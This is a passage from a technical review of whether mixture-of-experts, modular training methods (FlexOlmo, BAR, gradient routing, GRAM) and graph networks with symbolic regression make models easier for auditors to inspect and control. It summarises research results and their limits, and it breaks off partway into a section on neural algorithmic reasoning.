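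The expert scores are probably noisier, too, because the researchers tested each expert only on tokens routed to it. An average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of all tokens, or about 625 of the 5,000, and only a quarter of those were used for testing. This filtering makes sense for describing a neuron under the conditions in which it normally runs, but the probe's score then partly reflects sorting the router has already done. Filtering can also unbalance the examples and non-examples. If 90% of the tokens reaching an expert were examples of the concept, a probe that always predicted "yes" would get an F1 score of about 0.95 out of 1.

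The method also starts with a concept and searches for a matching neuron, whereas an auditor has to start with the neurons and work out what they represent. OLMoE's experts contain about a million neurons. At one neuron per concept, the experiment can show what at most 58 of them represent.

### Do the labels describe the whole job?

Herbst and colleagues then labeled hundreds of whole experts automatically. They gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert had made an especially large change to the hidden state, along with the words the expert promoted most, and asked it to describe the expert in one sentence. A second language model used the description to distinguish ten passages that strongly activated the expert from ten that activated other experts. For most descriptions, its F1 score was above 0.8.

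A test of the labels' effects on the output used prompts written to fit the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. For example, in "the elephant in the room", an expert labeled for idioms should run at the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases the labeled expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word. But only eight experts run per token, so reaching the top eight requires little more than running. On prompts written for other experts, the labeled expert didn't run in 80% of cases. An expert picked at random would be inactive on 87.5% of tokens, so this result adds little. Together the results show that the labels help predict when an expert will run.

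In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested the same labeling method under stricter conditions. They used ordinary passages instead of the strongest examples, and only 15% of the passages activated the expert. A passage also had to match the description in context. On OLMoE, the method's average F1 score was 0.305, and 19% of its descriptions scored zero. These scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones, because always answering "active" would have scored 0.67 in the original test and 0.26 in the stricter one.

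They explain this by proposing that each expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow subjects. To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break a hidden state down into many features, ideally with one meaning each. For each expert in one late layer of two models, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. The 20 features would form one group if the expert had a single subject, and about 17 groups if the features were random. The averages were 10.8 groups for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For example, one expert responded both to instructions in C++ code and to herbs and spices.

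Lasy and colleagues suggest two causes. Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Load balancing may also contribute, because if a training batch contains only a few documents, using the experts equally forces text about the same subject to spread across many of them.

Their own method lists many of an expert's features in one description, and it scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. These are the best results in the comparison, but on gpt-oss-20b more than half of the passages that the descriptions picked out did not activate the expert. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives similar evidence, based on judgments made by hand about the ten words most associated with each of 8,192 experts. About 15% of the experts were clear specialists in one concept, while 12% mainly handled very common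 tokens and leftovers from how the software splits up words.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because a label based on an expert's strongest responses can describe those responses correctly and still miss most of the other occasions on which the expert runs. Such a label is a useful starting point for an auditor, but an auditor who relied on it to rule out other behavior would often be wrong.

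### Routing as a record of the computation

An auditor could also look at the pattern of selected experts without labeling any of them. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) gives reasons to expect little from this. The router only multiplies the hidden state by fixed weights, so similar hidden states must lead to similar choices of experts, though different hidden states can lead to the same choice. Routing therefore reflects how the model arranges its hidden states, which researchers don't understand well in dense models either.

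In one test, researchers ran written solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem written by different AI models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same as solutions to different problems written by the same AI model.

The experts a model used while reading a prompt also did not predict which experts it used while writing the answer. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts. The routing diverged once the model began answering the question. An auditor who examined routing only on prompts would have missed the difference.

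### Less overlap inside an expert

The clearest reason to expect mixture-of-experts models to be easier to read comes from small artificial models. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained networks to compress a list of known features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap makes features harder to read because a strong signal for one looks like a weak signal for another.

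With the same total number of parameters, the dense network packed more features into each dimension than the mixtures. Raising the number of experts from 4 to 10 to 20 further reduced the overlap between features, since features in different experts can't interfere. The dense network reconstructed its input slightly better, although mixtures with more experts came close.

When Chaudhari and colleagues call an expert "more monosemantic", they mean that its features overlap less. Its individual neurons may still respond to several features, and the expert as a whole may hold unrelated ones. Their result is compatible with an expert that handles both C++ and spices and stores them with little overlap, even though its name would need to mention both.

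### Giving the experts roles

Some designers assign each expert a role in advance. In models that combine several kinds of data, such as a patient's lab results and clinical notes, one expert may handle what only the lab results show, another what only the notes show, a third what both show, and a fourth what can be learned only by combining the two. To enforce these roles, the designers replace one kind of data with noise during training and add losses that penalize an expert when its output doesn't respond as its role requires.

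In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) suspected that experts with different roles might still learn much the same thing, so they added a penalty on similarity between the experts' internal representations. They then ranked the input features by how important they seemed to the model's prediction. If the ranking is faithful, deleting the top features should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only those features should change it little.

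On three datasets, the penalty made the rankings more faithful without much loss of accuracy. A standard mixture without assigned roles showed similar gains. Kim and colleagues conclude that assigning roles may not be enough to make explanations faithful. Their test looks only at which inputs matter to the whole model, so a good score doesn't prove that each expert keeps to its role.

Assigned roles can also reduce performance. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) trained a small model to redraw sketches of five kinds of object. With one expert assigned to each kind, the error was 16.6. When the model chose how to divide the sketches among seven experts, the error fell to about 15.7. Some of the resulting groups included sketches from more than one of the named kinds.

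### Designs meant to be readable

If experts mix subjects because there are more subjects than experts, adding experts should reduce the mixing. In a vision model described in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), experts became steadily less polysemantic as their number rose from 32 to 1,024. *Monet*, by Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), has 262,144 experts in each layer. Each expert combines two shared parts, one from each of two sets of 512, so the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. However, changing one part changes all 512 experts that use it.

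In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) aimed instead for readable neurons. Their model, MoE-X, differs from a standard mixture in two ways. Its experts set all negative neuron values to zero, and its router estimates which experts will have the fewest active neurons and favors them.

To measure readability, the researchers trained models on records of chess games, where the true state of the board is always known. *Coverage* measures how well single neurons detect facts about the board, using the best neuron for each fact. *Reconstruction* measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons together. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

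| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 design) | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| Standard mixture (Switch) | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |

Monet scored below the dense model on both measures of readability. This comparison may understate Monet's readability, because the test scored neurons and Monet's designers wanted readable experts. MoE-X did best, mostly because of the change to its neurons. That change alone raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829, while the new router alone raised it only to 0.740.

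MoE-X predicts ordinary text better than GPT-2 models do, but it uses about 50% more parameters per token, so the standard mixture is a fairer comparison. Across two model sizes and four collections of text, the standard mixture predicted better in five of the eight cases and MoE-X in three. MoE-X therefore loses little capability at this scale, where the largest version used 555 million parameters per token. It makes neurons easier to read, but it is still unclear whether any of its eight experts has a job that a person could state.

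### Experts that work as a group

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) set out to build a mixture-of-experts model from which users can take only the experts they need. The model, which Ai2 released in May 2026, has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them per token. Each layer has 128 experts, one of them shared, and each token uses eight.

The training method relies on most documents being about one subject. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and selects the d experts with the highest averages. It must then choose every token's experts from that pool. d varies randomly between documents, so the model learns to work with pools of many sizes. Nobody labels the documents by subject, whereas Ai2's earlier FlexOlmo project used subject areas defined in advance.

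This would conflict with ordinary load balancing, which often encourages equal use of the experts within a few documents at a time. EMO instead balances use across many documents, so each document can be limited to its own pool of experts while the whole collection uses all of them.

With all its experts, EMO performs about as well as a standard mixture trained on the same trillion tokens, though it scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of five sets of benchmarks. Its scores fall much less than the standard model's when experts are removed. For each subject, the researchers ranked the experts by how much the router used them on a few sample questions, then kept only the highest-ranked ones. EMO lost about 1 percentage point with 25% of its experts and about 3 with 12.5%, while the standard model lost about 10 and 15.

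On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, EMO scored 42.8 with all experts, 41.4 with 32 and 39.9 with 16. Guessing gives 25, so using only 16 experts lost about a sixth of the model's advantage over guessing. Small subsets of experts did less well on MMLU's miscellaneous "other" category, where smaller models trained from scratch beat them.

### Independence without a stated meaning

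These results are good evidence that a group of experts is independent in one sense, because it can do most of the work in a subject without the other experts. The group still depends on the shared expert and all the attention stages, and its experts were all trained jointly. In another test, the researchers took out 32 experts, trained them further, and put them back. The full model improved but didn't match the 32 experts working alone, so recombining them with the other experts undid some of the gain.

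Independence in this sense also doesn't confine a capability to one group of experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could switch off the experts for a risky subject, such as some kinds of biomedical knowledge. But their experiments kept the experts for a subject and deleted the others. To show that switching off a subject works, someone would have to delete its experts and check that the remaining ones can't handle that subject.

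The evidence about meaning comes from a separate analysis, in which the researchers grouped tokens by how the router treated them and had an AI system name the groups. The standard model's groups had names such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's had names such as "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections". Ai2's release announcement, *EMO* (2026), gives the example of a health article. EMO puts nearly all of the article's tokens in the health group, while the standard model puts more of them in a group for possessives and definite articles than in any other.

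The names describe the text that a group of experts receives, not what any one expert does with it. Wang, Bhagia and Min propose monitoring for mismatches, such as a mathematics question that activates the creative writing experts. That could catch some faults, but dangerous medical advice would probably activate the health experts just as sound advice would.

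## What does an auditor gain when experts are trained apart and joined later?

In an ordinary network, any training example can adjust any weight, so nobody can name the documents that shaped a particular group of weights. Jointly trained experts, such as those in Wang and colleagues' EMO, have much the same problem, because the router assigns tokens to experts during training and so determines what each expert learns from.

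Developers who train each expert separately know which data went into it. An auditor can then ask which data shaped an expert, whether someone can remove that expert, and what it computes. Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models* lists accountability among the potential benefits. It says that if a module has learned from personal, copyrighted or biased data, its developers can find the module and remove or retrain it. The article adds that this potential still needs substantial research.

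### Copying one model and joining the copies

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Llama 2, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on computer code and one on Wikipedia, with no communication between them. They then joined the copies and the original into one mixture of experts. In each layer, they kept the four feed-forward networks as separate experts and averaged the four sets of attention weights. They then trained the joined model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens so that a new router could learn where to send each token.

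The joined model averaged 47.9 across the tests. A mixture trained jointly on the same data averaged 46.3, and a dense model 44.5. However, the last stage prevents an auditor from tying each expert to its own training data, because Wikipedia text could now change the code expert. In a shorter trial, the researchers kept the experts' weights fixed during this stage and the average score stayed the same, but the attention weights were still trained on all the data.

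### FlexOlmo

Ai2 designed FlexOlmo for organizations that can't share their data, such as hospitals. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe four steps:

1. The developer trains a public model, in this case one with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text, and gives each data owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates the feed-forward network in every layer, which turns the copy into a mixture of two experts. The owner freezes everything that came from the public model and trains only the new expert on the private data.
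3. The owner also trains a list of numbers, rᵢ, that the router will use to score the new expert. The list starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, so that similar text gets a high score.
4. The developer puts all the experts and their lists into one model, which can run without further training.

For a token with hidden state x, the joined model ranks expert i above the public expert when

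rᵢ·x + bᵢ > r_pub·x

The constant bᵢ is negative. It compensates for training in which each private expert competed with the public expert but never with the other private ones.

Each private expert is trained alongside the frozen public expert, which serves as an anchor and makes the private experts work better together. In a test with four experts (public, mathematics, code and educational text), the joined model averaged 46.7 without any further training. When the private experts were trained without the anchor, the average was 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

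An optional step that tunes the router on public data raised the average score to 47.8. A jointly trained mixture scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation, which was enough to train on only half the data. It scored 51.5 with all the data and twice the computation. Keeping the data apart therefore reduced performance little or not at all when computation was fixed, but joint training was better for developers who could use more computation.

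The full version adds experts for news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion parameters and uses about 20 billion of them on each token. It averaged 52.4 on a larger set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model, but Shi and colleagues did not train a joint model of this size for comparison.

### Replacing one expert at a time

FlexOlmo covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the later stages, in which a model learns to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse dangerous requests. Its method, BAR, starts from a finished 7-billion-parameter assistant and adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. All four experts train on example answers. The mathematics and code experts also train on additional specialist text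 beforehand and with reinforcement learning afterwards, which strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Freezing all the shared parts, as FlexOlmo does, did not work for BAR. The tool expert needed new tokens for its commands, and it scored 20.3 on tool use with the word representations and output layer frozen, compared with 46.4 with them unfrozen. Reinforcement learning for mathematics made no progress until the attention weights could change too. BAR therefore unfreezes more of the shared parts at each stage and averages the experts' versions of those parts when it joins the experts. It also trains a router on 5% of the example answers.

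BAR, the joined model, averaged 49.1 over seven categories of tests. A model retrained jointly on all the data averaged 50.5, or 47.8 without the specialist reading. The gap was larger in code, where BAR scored 49.9 and full joint retraining scored 59.6. BAR did better on safety, with 94.0 against 90.4.

BAR's main advantage is in maintenance. Replacing the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than two points. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised its score from 43.2 to 56.2, again with little effect elsewhere. For an auditor, this means a developer can repair one expert without retraining the others, but the whole model still needs retesting because scores in other categories change slightly.

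### What leaves with an expert

Deleting a FlexOlmo expert and its list of router scores removes everything the model learned from that expert's private data, because the data changed nothing else in the model. This guarantee is unusually strong, and an auditor could check part of it by comparing the frozen weights with those of the public model, number by number. The comparison would not show whether the owner trained the expert only on the stated data.

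When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from FlexOlmo, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. But removing a dataset doesn't necessarily remove the associated ability. The public model, trained on web text from which a classifier had removed the news articles, already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo. On coding tests, the public model scored 1.1, but a copy trained further on only the mathematics data scored 15.8, close to the full model's 17.2. Removing the code expert would therefore probably not stop the model from writing code.

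While an expert is part of the model, some of its training data may also be recoverable. The researchers gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and counted how many the models could complete almost word for word. The public model, which had never seen the data, completed 0.1%, and FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert completed 0.7%. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data use a training method with formal privacy guarantees.

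Morrison and colleagues added BAR's experts one at a time. Comparing each row of their results with the row above it shows roughly what a developer loses by leaving an expert out, though each row is a newly joined model with its own router.

| Experts | Chat | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Anchor and math | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
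| Code added | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| Tool use added | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety added | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Without the tool expert, the model is no better at using tools than it was at the start. But it still scores 74.9 on safety without the safety expert, far above the initial 51.3. Every expert's training includes general instruction data, and the model evidently learns some caution from it. A mathematics expert scored 43.2 on safety when trained without that data and 72.7 when trained with it. The chat score fell by ten points, which qualifies the claim that BAR preserves existing abilities.

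### How the shared parts weaken the separation

FlexOlmo's optional router tuning slightly weakens its guarantee. Each owner trains a classifier to pick the public documents that most resemble its private data, and the tuning uses those documents to adjust the scores for every expert. If an owner later withdraws, the remaining experts' scores still reflect its choice of documents. This influence is probably small, and a developer who wants to avoid it can skip the tuning, which added only about one point to the full model's average.

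The mixing goes further in BAR. Reinforcement learning on mathematics changes the attention weights, and averaging carries part of that change into the finished model, where it would remain even if the mathematics expert were deleted. A developer who had kept the separate versions could average them again without the mathematics version, but an auditor who received only the finished model could not.

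Every expert is also built from the shared starting model. If that model learned something harmful from the public data, removing experts won't undo it, and replacing the model under BAR requires retraining every expert. Some newer designs rely on the starting model even more. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), a Danish project for national language models adopted FlexOlmo but found full-size experts too large for its partners' computers. Its version, described in *FlexMoRE* (2026), replaces most experts with small sets of corrections to the public expert. This cuts the number of parameters by more than two thirds, but the public expert has to run whenever one of these small experts does.

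Developers also have a reason to mix the training data itself. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that strictly specialized models combined badly when all their weights were averaged. Merging a model that gives short answers with one that reasons at length produced a model with a single style, rather than one that switched between the two. Models that had each trained on a mixture of both goals combined well. BAR's general instruction data serves a similar purpose. In both cases, the data that makes the parts easier to join also makes it harder to tell which part learned what.

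### Confining knowledge within one training run

Developers can also train a single network and control which of its parameters learn from which examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general method for this. It takes the gradient, the list of values from which training works out each weight's change, and multiplies it by a mask that depends on the example. In the simplest form, weight j changes in response to example x by

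−η · mⱼ(x) · gⱼ(x)

where g is the gradient, η sets the step size, and m is 1 to allow the change or 0 to block it. A developer who wants to be able to remove virology can reserve some units for it and block virology texts from changing anything else. Setting the reserved units to zero after training should then remove the subject.

Leaving virology texts out of the training data would be easier, but it only works if the developer finds them all. Gradient routing can still work when some are missed, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved units have learned from labeled examples, they also respond to similar unlabeled ones. This reduces the model's errors on those examples, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same thing. In one experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position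 in the hidden state, and the words most closely aligned with that position came to include "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

The early method was crude, though. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "vaccine". Deleting the reserved units raised the loss by 1.69 on dangerous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. After a short repair on ordinary text and retraining on two biology documents, the increases were 0.18 on the dangerous texts and 0.03 on the ordinary text, so the removal was selective only after the repair. In their smaller experiments, routing more data did more damage to other abilities.

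Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and called it selective gradient masking. They divided the training data into three groups:

- Texts labeled as belonging to the unwanted subject run through the whole network but change only the reserved parameters.
- Texts labeled as safe run with the reserved parameters switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work alone.
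- Unlabeled texts run through everything and can change everything.

They first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. For Spanish, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (parallel parts of an attention stage) and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer. To imitate a poor classifier, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The rest of the network had, in effect, learned from less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish. This share was lower in larger models, although the largest was still tiny by current standards.

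The tradeoff was weaker English performance. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, the model finished training about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data was after 80% of its training.

### How well the removal holds

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, the model knew less biology than models trained without the biology articles, even when those models were also trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Articles on other subjects often contain some biology, and masking let the model learn from them while absorbing less of that biology. The method needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

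The researchers then tried to teach the models biology again. A model that had learned biology normally, then had that knowledge suppressed by a standard "unlearning" method, recovered after 13 million tokens of biology text. The masked model needed 92 million, as many as a model trained with the strict filter. Some of this resistance may come from the masked model's slightly weaker general performance. The tests measured only how well the models predict biology text, not whether they could help someone do anything dangerous. A user can also still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

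In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing to train one model whose knowledge of several subjects can be removed separately. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer next to a large shared core. In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could give a trusted virologist the core and the virology module, and the public only the core.

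The researchers scored each model by the fraction of training an ordinary model would need to match it. With complete labels, GRAM came close to separate models trained on filtered data, using a fifth of the training compute. With only half the data labeled, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, meaning it still predicted text on them as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. Filtering removed less, leaving a score of 0.85. Much of the ability GRAM kept is general skill with language, which removal is meant to preserve. The gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

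GRAM separates its training data less strictly than FlexOlmo does. In the main experiment, half the batches of specialist text also updated the shared core, which improves performance on the specialist subjects. An auditor therefore can't use the training log to prove that the core is free of virology, and the evidence for removal comes from testing the model afterwards. Roland and colleagues also acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, and that they don't know whether later training on instructions would preserve the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since applied gradient routing to later training in models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, the largest it has been used on so far.

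An auditor may have to choose between two kinds of assurance. FlexOlmo can guarantee that a dataset no longer influences the model, but the model may have learned the same ability from other data. Gradient routing targets the ability itself, whatever data it came from, but provides only measurements, not a guarantee.

### The label names the data

Neither FlexOlmo nor GRAM determines what a module computes. A FlexOlmo expert has about 4 billion parameters, and training sets them as freely as in any other feed-forward network. Roland and colleagues state that GRAM also places no constraints on how a module represents what it learns. The name "math expert" reliably describes the expert's training data, which the names of jointly trained experts usually don't, but it doesn't describe how the expert solves equations.

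An expert's name may not even predict when it runs. In Branch-Train-MiX, the joined model trained with a load-balancing loss used the code expert most for both mathematics and code. Without that loss, the code expert went nearly unused, and the mathematics expert handled most of the input in every subject. The experts had the same separate training in both versions, so the difference came from how Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained the joined model.

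BAR's results are a similar warning. The mathematics expert scored 55.8 on mathematics when paired only with the anchor. When the joined model could use only the router's top two experts for each token, it scored 23.4, no better than the initial model. It scored 19.5 with three experts and 55.1 with four, most likely because the router often ranked the mathematics expert fourth on mathematics questions. An auditor also has little chance of narrowing down where an answer came from if the model needs four of its five experts for every token.

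Cloud and colleagues suggest a more modest use for such modules, as alarms. If a module contains most of a model's knowledge of virology, strong activity there could alert a developer that a conversation has turned to the subject. No one would need to understand the module for this to work. But like the monitoring proposed for EMO, it would show only the subject of a request, not whether the request is dangerous.

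## Can a network built as a graph be reduced to rules that people can check?

An auditor can know what data a module learned from without knowing what it computes. In a few fields, though, researchers have replaced a trained module with a short formula or a complete table of rules, which people can check directly. Most of this work uses graph neural networks, which treat their input as objects (nodes) joined by relations (edges). Such a network applies the same small function to every edge, so anyone who works out that function understands a large part of the network.

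### Two bodies and two functions

Suppose a network has to predict how two bodies accelerate under gravity. Each body is a node, and a list of numbers vᵢ gives its position, velocity and mass. The network works in three steps:

1. The *message function* φᵉ takes the numbers for a receiving body i and a sending body j and computes a message, eᵢⱼ = φᵉ(vᵢ, vⱼ).
2. The network adds up all the messages that body i receives.
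3. The *node function* φᵛ takes vᵢ and that sum and computes the acceleration of body i.

Newton's physics has the same structure. If the masses are 2 and 3, the distance is 1 and the gravitational constant is 1, each body feels a force of 6. Dividing that force by each body's mass gives accelerations of 3 and 2. The message function could therefore compute the force, and the node function could divide it by the mass. With a third body, adding its message would correspond to adding its force.

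The two functions are modules, and the summed message is their interface. The interface is closed, because information about one body can affect the prediction for another only through the messages. But developers usually train both functions jointly on the final accelerations, so the messages don't have to be forces.

### From messages to formulas

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) tested whether the messages in a graph network come to represent forces. They simulated groups of four or eight particles that attract or repel each other, and trained graph networks to predict the accelerations without giving them the force between any two particles.

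In the standard version, each message had 100 numbers. The bottleneck version allowed only two or three, matching the number of dimensions in the simulated space. A sparse version kept all 100 but penalized their absolute size, which pushes unneeded numbers toward zero. A noisy version made the messages partly random and used a penalty that served the same purpose. The first two columns below are for a gravity-like force in two dimensions. R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in the largest message components that the true force explains.

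| Messages | Prediction error | R² with true force | Force laws recovered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | 1.6 | 0.993 | 8 |
| Sparse | 1.2 | 0.990 | 6 |
| Noisy | 9.3 | 0.770 | 4 |

The standard and bottleneck networks predicted equally well, but only the bottleneck's messages matched the force. The graph structure alone did not give the messages a physical meaning, because they also had to be small.

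To recover the laws, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a function's inputs and outputs. The program generates many formulas, keeps those that are accurate and simple, and repeatedly alters and recombines them. It returns the best formula at each level of complexity, which is roughly the number of symbols. Cranmer and colleagues then chose the one with the highest score:

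score = −Δ log(error) / Δ complexity

This rewards a large drop in error for a small increase in complexity. For a force proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance, raising the complexity from 14 to 16 cut the error from 2.48 to 0.47. Raising it further to 22 only reduced the error to 0.38. The rule therefore selects the formula at 16:

message = (4.59 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r²

Here m₂ is the sender's mass, and Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along each axis.

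Splitting the network into modules makes this search feasible. If each of two functions has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for them separately means considering two billion formulas. When the researchers applied the same program directly to data from a six-body simulation, it found only meaningless formulas that fit badly.

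### Why a message may not equal the force

The formula above differs somewhat from the force the researchers simulated, which is proportional to m₁m₂Δx/r² along the x axis and m₁m₂Δy/r² along the y axis. The learned message mixes the two directions and leaves out m₁, the receiver's mass.

The mixing has a mathematical explanation. Suppose a network predicts accelerations perfectly for any number of bodies. Forces add up, so two messages together must have the same effect as the sum of their separate effects:

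φᵛ(v, e₁ + e₂) = φᵛ(v, e₁) + φᵛ(v, e₂)

The node function must therefore be linear in the message, so it can only rotate or stretch the message. If the message has as many numbers as the force has components, the node function is reversible, and every message is the true force in a different coordinate system. Training doesn't favor the usual x and y axes, because the node function can always convert back. When the message has 100 numbers, many different messages produce the same acceleration, so we can no longer infer from this argument what they contain.

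In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) also found formulas without the receiver's mass. They explain that the message function can compute an acceleration instead of a force, and the node function then only has to pass on the total. Both arrangements give identical predictions, so an auditor could label the message "force" and be wrong by a factor of m₁. This mistake is related to a reasoning shortcut but is less serious, because a person who has the formula can see the difference and correct the label.

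### What the designers supplied

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known law. They predicted how dense the matter is around each of 215,854 clumps of dark matter in a simulated universe, using the properties of neighboring clumps. The formula they extracted had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simple formula designed by hand.

The researchers then repeated the process without the densest fifth of the clumps. On the clumps used for training, the network's average error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the excluded clumps, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089. The formula generalized better, but the gap on the training data shows that it does not fully describe the network. Checking the formula therefore does not verify the network, so a developer who wants to rely on that check should run the formula instead.

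Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to the real solar system in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) without giving it their masses. Each body had one adjustable number that could serve as its mass. Symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the message function. The formula predicted orbits more accurately than the network did.

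But the researchers had supplied a great deal in advance. They chose the bodies and assumed that forces act between pairs. They built in Newton's second law by dividing the sum of each body's messages by its adjustable number, and his third law by making the two messages between any pair equal and opposite. They chose suitable coordinates and randomly rotated the training data so that no direction was special. Lemos and colleagues say the discovery was possible only because of assumptions like these.

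The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average, and the worst estimates were for bodies with little influence on the others, such as small moons. A wrong mass for such a body hardly changes any prediction, so training did little to correct it. Accurate predictions are therefore not enough for an auditor to trust the learned masses. When the researchers replaced the message function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%.

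### When the relations or objects are unknown

Several projects from 2026 need less information about the relations. *Hamiltonian Graph Inference Networks* (2026) infers which particles interact from recordings of their motion. *Interpretable Relational Inference with LLM-Guided Symbolic Dynamics Modeling* (2026) searches for the connections and the formulas together, while a language model revises the list of terms allowed in the formulas. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) extends the approach to equations for quantities that vary continuously over space and time. Symbolic regression can also work without assuming that forces act in pairs. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) recovers a force that arises only among three bodies together. But all four start with particles, variables or measurement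 points that people have already identified.

A network without a suitable structure can predict motion well and still contain no recognizable law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on planetary orbits. When the researchers trained it further to predict forces and applied symbolic regression, they got a different law of gravity for each sample of data, and all of them were wrong. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on the cause of this failure, reports that it persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

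Tan and colleagues replaced feed-forward networks with formulas in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. To keep the search for formulas manageable, they compressed each network's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8. Replacing one network raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, by 0.44. Replacing four raised it by about three points. They wanted to make the model faster, and the replacements did little to make it readable. The formulas are short, but nobody knows what their variables stand for, because each of the 32 numbers is a mixture of many internal values.

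### Learning a known algorithm

In neural algorithmic reasoning, developers train a network to imitate an existing algorithm step by step. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021), a DeepMind article that set out the field's aims, explains the approach's appeal with the example of sorting. A sorting program comes with a contract, which guarantees that if the input is a finite list of whole numbers, the output will contain the same numbers in ascending order. An ordinary neural network can't offer this guarantee, however well it does in tests.

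Breadth-first search is a simple algorithm of this type. It starts at one node of a graph and spreads outward. At each step, it marks every unreached node next to a reached one as reached, and records which neighbor each was reached from. The rules are the same for a graph of any size.

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) trained networks on graphs with at most 16 nodes and tested them on graphs up to 100 times larger. The table compares their design with the earlier Pointer Graph Network on breadth-first search.

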